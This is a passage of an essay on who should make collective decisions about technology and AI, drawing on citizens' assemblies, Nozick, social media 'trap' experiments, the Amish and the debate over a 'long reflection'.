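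This was an unusually easy case because hardly anyone defends these systems in public and no country expects to fall behind its rivals without them. The EU can also regulate only its own market. It could ban the sale of a superintelligent system there, but it couldn't stop a company from training one in Texas, and people in the EU would still share the risk if the system got out of control. About 5% of the world's people live in the EU. The rest had no vote on its rules, though some may benefit from them if companies find it simpler to make one safe version of a product for everyone.

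### From advice to decision

Ireland's assembly and the EU's ban had more effect than the other attempts because in each case an institution already had the power to make binding rules, through a procedure people had accepted before the question came up. Someone who voted to keep Ireland's ban on abortion could think the result was wrong and still accept that a referendum was the proper way to decide. The procedures also had to produce an answer. Once parliament had called the referendum, voters would either keep the amendment or repeal it, whereas a company or ministry that receives survey results may choose to do nothing.

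A politician's promise to act on people's advice isn't reliable. In 2019 Emmanuel Macron told an assembly of 150 randomly chosen French people that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", but he later dropped or weakened many of them. The German-speaking region of Belgium has a more reliable arrangement. Since 2019 its parliament has had to debate the recommendations of its citizens' assemblies and give reasons when it rejects one. An AI company could adopt the same rule for its consultations. The company would keep the final say, but the public could at least see which of their principles it had rejected and why.

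Irish voters and the EU could decide without worrying much about what other countries were doing. Ireland could change its abortion law whatever France did, and Europeans lose nothing if Americans keep their "nudify" apps. With superintelligence, the same procedures might help a government reach a clear decision, but rivalry with other countries might make that decision hard to keep.

Organisers can already recruit an assembly from the whole world. In 2021 the Global Assembly on the climate chose 100 people by lottery from places picked at random, weighted by population, and provided interpreters and internet connections for those who needed them. Its members presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. The governments there had no duty to reply, and there was no world parliament to vote on the proposals.

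## Should everyone have to make the same transition?

There is no world parliament for a world assembly to report to, but perhaps humanity doesn't need one. People could make different transitions instead, and then nobody would have to find out what eight billion people want. One country might automate most of its work while its neighbour kept human teachers and doctors, and within each country people could decide for themselves how much of their lives to change.

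### Nozick's many communities

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for an arrangement like this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed a few dozen very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner, and thought it absurd to suppose that one kind of society could be best for all of them.

Nozick asks you to imagine that you can create any world you like, with anyone in it. The people in it can do the same, and will leave if they can imagine a world that suits them better, so a world lasts only if nobody wants to leave it. If you make yourself emperor and everyone else your servant, for example, the others will soon leave.

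Real people can't create worlds, so the nearest equivalent is a society in which anyone may found a community, join one that will accept them, or leave. A community can be as strict as its members like, even banning private property or television, as long as nobody has to live there. Nozick calls this a "framework for utopia" because it lets people pursue many utopias without forcing any of them on others.

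He also thought people know too little to design a good society in advance, and do better by trying many and abandoning the ones that fail. Suppose ten communities have to decide whether to adopt a technology, and each has a 30% chance of deciding wrongly, independently of the others. If one authority with the same chance of error decides for all ten, there is a 30% chance that everyone gets the mistake. If they decide separately, three will go wrong on average, and the chance that all ten do is

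0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006.

The three can then copy the seven. (If all ten buy their AI systems from the same company, their mistakes won't be independent, and much of this advantage disappears.)

Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Europe once benefited in this way from having many governments. The Ming court stopped sending out its great fleets after the 1430s, and China had no other government to continue the voyages. When Portugal turned Columbus down, he could try Castile. But the Spanish conquest and its diseases nearly wiped out the Taíno people of the Caribbean, who would have been better off if one refusal had stopped him.

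When a mistake in one place harms people everywhere, the unilateralist's curse applies. With the same numbers, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten communities goes wrong, so a single decision is better. Nozick's argument therefore depends on communities' mistakes mostly harming their own members.

Nozick knew that real communities differ from his imaginary worlds. They affect one another, moving between them is expensive, and children may grow up without learning about the alternatives. He allowed for a central authority that could settle disputes between communities and protect people's right to leave, so even his framework needs some rules that bind everyone.

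### Refusing alone and refusing together

The right to leave is worth less if other people's choices have made it harder to refuse. A pensioner in Stockholm may prefer cash to cards and phone apps, but she can't pay for the bus with it. Nobody forbade her to use cash, but most other passengers stopped using it and the transport company stopped accepting it.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this kind of pressure in money. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much someone would have to pay them to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. They would later draw a cash offer at random, and a student would get it only if her answers implied that she would accept it. This encouraged honest answers, because exaggerating couldn't raise the offer and could lose her a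 deal she wanted.

They then changed what the other students would be doing. In one version, the researchers would also offer the other participants at her university money to leave, so some presumably would. In the last version, all participating students, including her, would deactivate their accounts, and she could either demand payment for this or pay to make it happen.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
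|---|---|---|
| She leaves and the others stay | Users want $55 | Users want $47 |
| She leaves and some others probably do too | Users want $39 | Users want $37 |
| All participants leave | Users would pay $24 | Users would pay $6 |
| All participants leave, counting non-users' answers too | Students would pay $43 | Students would pay $9 |

These figures are averages. In the third version, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform, which means many students were using a platform they would have paid to get rid of.

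The answers are consistent because "without TikTok" means something different each time. A student who leaves alone misses conversations that everyone around her is having, but there are no such conversations to miss if everyone leaves. Part of her $55 is therefore the price of avoiding a loss that other users have created. Among users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok told the researchers they stayed mainly because they feared missing out.

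The usual way of valuing a platform misses this. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users and estimated that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X were each worth an average of $78 to $101 a month per user. But they asked how much money each person would accept to leave while everyone else stayed, which is only the first of the three questions.

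The experiment has limits. College students may fear being left out more than older people do, and four weeks without TikTok on one campus is very different from a world without it. According to an earlier paper on the experiment, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the researchers told students that the mass deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of their university signed up. In the Instagram survey, participants thought this about 45% likely. Students' stated preferences also didn't fully match the payments. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who valued it negatively. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, more than the 46% who valued it negatively. The exact size of the trap is therefore uncertain. Still, students weren't simply complaining about their phones, since only 5% preferred a world without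 maps apps.

AI may produce the same pressure. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 993 American parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's education. Parents offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. The researchers told about half of the parents that pupils who had studied with unrestricted AI later did nearly 20% worse at quantitative reasoning without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects but offered as much for the subscription as the others. But more of them favoured a common rule, with 57% preferring a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

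Better information and individual choice would not have helped these parents. They could believe the warning, want a ban, and still buy the subscription because they feared their child would fall behind.

Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) report in *Non-User Externalities* that such harms to non-users are common across the 25 product markets they surveyed. They distinguish these harms from ordinary pollution because a student who feels left out of Instagram can protect herself by joining, while someone who breathes a factory's smoke can't protect herself by opening a factory. Each student who joins makes things slightly worse for those who haven't, so a platform can keep growing even when most of the people joining wish it didn't exist.

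A law doesn't necessarily get people out of such a trap, because whether each person complies may still depend on whether others do. In December 2025 Australia banned under-16s from the major social media platforms. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed teenagers four months later and found, in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), that about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying. Teenagers said they would comply only if two out of three of their peers did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. Two months later, compliance had fallen to about 5%.

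### How the Amish decide

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, decide as a group which technologies to use. Many churches have accepted gas grills, LED lights on buggies and battery-powered hand tools, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*. The Amish don't let members own cars, because people who travel by horse stay close to home and see their neighbours. Members can generally ride in other people's cars.

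The local church district, which Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, describes as about sixteen to twenty households, makes the decision. It takes up such questions twice a year. A bishop can speed up a change or slow it down, but he can't decide for the church. Jameson Wetmore, a scholar of technology, told UnHerd how a question typically arises. A man gets tired of his axe and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbours may look at him sternly, but he hasn't broken any rule. At the next meeting, the members discuss whether they want people to keep using chainsaws.

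One Amish member tries the technology first, but his trial doesn't decide whether the community will adopt it. The members can see what a chainsaw does in their own woods and still refuse it while few people depend on it. This is a good practical answer to the Collingridge dilemma. They have also watched what cars and televisions did to their non-Amish neighbours, and the first society to adopt a technology doesn't have that kind of evidence.

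*Amish Technology* (Wetmore, 2007) reports that the Amish require a technology to reinforce their tradition and religion, not just be compatible with them. They therefore consider more than a device's intended use. An inverter, which turns battery power into household current, might run a useful tool, but it could also power a television, according to Peaceful Societies, a university website that summarises Wetmore's work. Rules are often looser further from home. Nolt gives the example of a church that bans power tools in a member's home workshop but lets a contractor use more equipment on outsiders' building sites.

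This works among the Amish partly because members agree on what technology is for. They also know each other, so nobody can keep a car secret for long. Members are baptised as adults and promise to follow the church's rules. Those who break that promise and won't repent face shunning, which can mean that relatives no longer eat at the same table as them. A secular town of 50,000 people could hold a meeting every six months, but it would lack most of what makes the Amish follow the decisions.

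Shunning also makes it hard to describe members as free to leave, and children have little say. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about fourteen. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked the children what they wanted. An adult with an eighth-grade education and no family outside the community has the right to leave that Nozick cares about, but may find it very hard to use. Most young people do choose baptism, though, and those who leave before it aren't normally shunned.

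The Amish also depend on people who decided differently. They go to modern hospitals, and most of their customers live in the modern economy. In the late 1960s, dairies in Pennsylvania required farmers to store milk in refrigerated tanks. Amish farmers who refused would have lost their main buyers, so their leaders accepted the tanks, on condition that diesel engines cooled them and that nobody collected milk on Sundays. Deciding as a community gave them better terms than any single farmer could have got, but they were still under pressure to accept the tanks.

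### The long reflection

An Amish district that regrets a decision can usually change it at a later meeting. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have been more concerned with choices that nobody could reverse. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a low level and keep it there. It would then begin a "long reflection", in which people consider what they ultimately want and put off any irreversible step until they are confident of its general direction. Humanity would set out to achieve its potential only after that, perhaps by settling other star systems. Ord suggested that the reflection might last centuries, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

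If the future could be enormously long, a delay of a few centuries would take up only a small part of it, while a mistake that nobody can correct could spoil all of it. The proposal also doesn't require people to agree now about what a good future would be.

However, they would have to agree to wait. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues that this would require far more control than Ord suggests. Irreversible change usually comes from many people making small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from one dramatic decision, and within a few decades the combined result is too hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require an institution that supervised much of ordinary life everywhere, which Hanson thinks would deserve the name "world government".

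He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a world devoted to discussing values would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it indefinitely, causing the lock-in that the reflection was meant to avoid.

Stocker made a related case before Hanson did, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. He asked why people who had managed 10,000 years of shared philosophy would ever want to stop, and he doubted that anyone could solve moral philosophy in isolation. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress would damage people's ability to reason and improve morally. That seems plausible, since people have often revised their values in response to new ways of living.

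Ord partly answers Hanson. In a passage Hanson quotes, Ord rejects a single point of control over the world and asks for only the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that would stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. A few such limits wouldn't require anyone to supervise ordinary life. But Ord proposed them to prevent catastrophe, and his examples of steps to delay during the reflection include genetically improving our biology. Millions of parents might want to do this for their children, and an authority that stopped them all for centuries would be much closer to what Hanson fears. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against pausing everything irreversible, but much weaker against pausing a few things that only a few organisations can do.

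Another reply, in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present human values, so he sees less reason to accept a delay that protects them. That may explain why he finds a long reflection unattractive, but it doesn't answer his point about enforcement, which worries people who do share those values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill acknowledged the paradox that people might have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

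The order of the stages is also a problem. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an overview of the debate, notes that reducing risk may itself require the kind of decisions people were supposed to postpone. Setting up a permanent world authority to make humanity safe enough to reflect would be one of the most consequential choices people could make, and they would have to make it before the reflection began.

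### MacAskill's "viatopia"

MacAskill has since proposed a broader aim in *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation where he works. A viatopia is a state of society on course for a future close to the best possible one, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one version, but there could be others. He compares humanity to people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they ought to end up but can still see that they should climb to higher ground.

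MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which means choosing a final state and aiming for it, and with what the writer Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism", which means tackling the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopians have a bad record because later generations usually find their perfect societies appalling. But he thinks solving problems one by one won't be enough if superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people will need some way to decide which matter most. His provisional list of things worth having, whatever people are aiming for, includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds that society should keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

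Viatopia partly escapes Hanson's objection because communities could keep changing and learning from each other, much as Nozick wanted. But MacAskill also wants the arrangement to be hard to overturn, so somebody would still have to protect it. The goals on the list can also conflict. Faster AI development might bring abundance sooner but leave fewer futures open, and the concept of viatopia doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. Nozick would also have questioned a near-best future for everybody, unless it contained many different communities.

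### Which decisions belong where

In a forum comment, Charbel Raphael suggests combining these approaches, with local experiments in living, money set aside for the most pressing problems, and viatopia as a shared culture that doesn't dictate the destination. That seems sensible, but someone still has to work out who should decide what.

An individual can decide when the effects fall mainly on her and she would lose about as much by refusing whatever other people do. A community should decide when its members' choices put pressure on each other, as long as most of that pressure comes from inside the community, its mistakes don't affect outsiders, and it can reverse its decision. Its members should also be able to leave. A decision binds everyone when one actor can impose the result on people everywhere, leaving them nowhere else to go.

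| Decision | Who can take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use a chatbot for private advice | Each adult | Refusing is still easy if her neighbours accept |
| Whether to take a medicine that AI helped to design | Each patient | She bears most of the risk and the benefit |
| Whether pupils may use AI for homework | Schools, or a country where schools compete | Parents who refuse alone fear that their child will fall behind, and a school can change the rule next year |
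| Whether AI systems may judge benefit claims | Each country | Residents share one welfare system, and other countries can watch the results |
| Whether to publish an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic | Everyone | Nobody can recall the copies, and diseases cross borders |
| Whether to build a superintelligence that people may be unable to control | Everyone | One project could endanger people in every community |

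The cases in the last two rows require only limits on a few specific acts, though people would still disagree about the threshold for agreeing to those limits. If superintelligence were left to separate communities, the most willing one would decide for all the others. A worldwide ban would also impose something on everyone, including patients who might have benefited, so neither option leaves people free to go their own way.

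Some decisions move from one row to another. A teenager's use of an AI companion may be a private matter while few of her friends have one, but become more like Instagram once they all do. A school may be too small to set its own rules on AI in homework if its pupils compete for university places with pupils from schools that allow it. The right group to decide is usually the smallest one that contains most of the pressure to use the technology, and that group may have to grow as the technology spreads.

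It is harder to say who should decide how AI is used at work. A translator can refuse to use AI, but her clients can hire someone cheaper who uses it. If every translator in her country refuses, the clients can hire abroad. It would be excessive to make all of humanity agree on how to translate a manual, but no smaller group can fully protect her old income. A country could still make refusing less costly, for instance by giving her an income while she retrains.

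A larger group can sometimes keep a choice open for individuals without making it for them. Since October 2024, Norwegian law has required most shops to accept cash. Customers who prefer to pay by phone can still do so.
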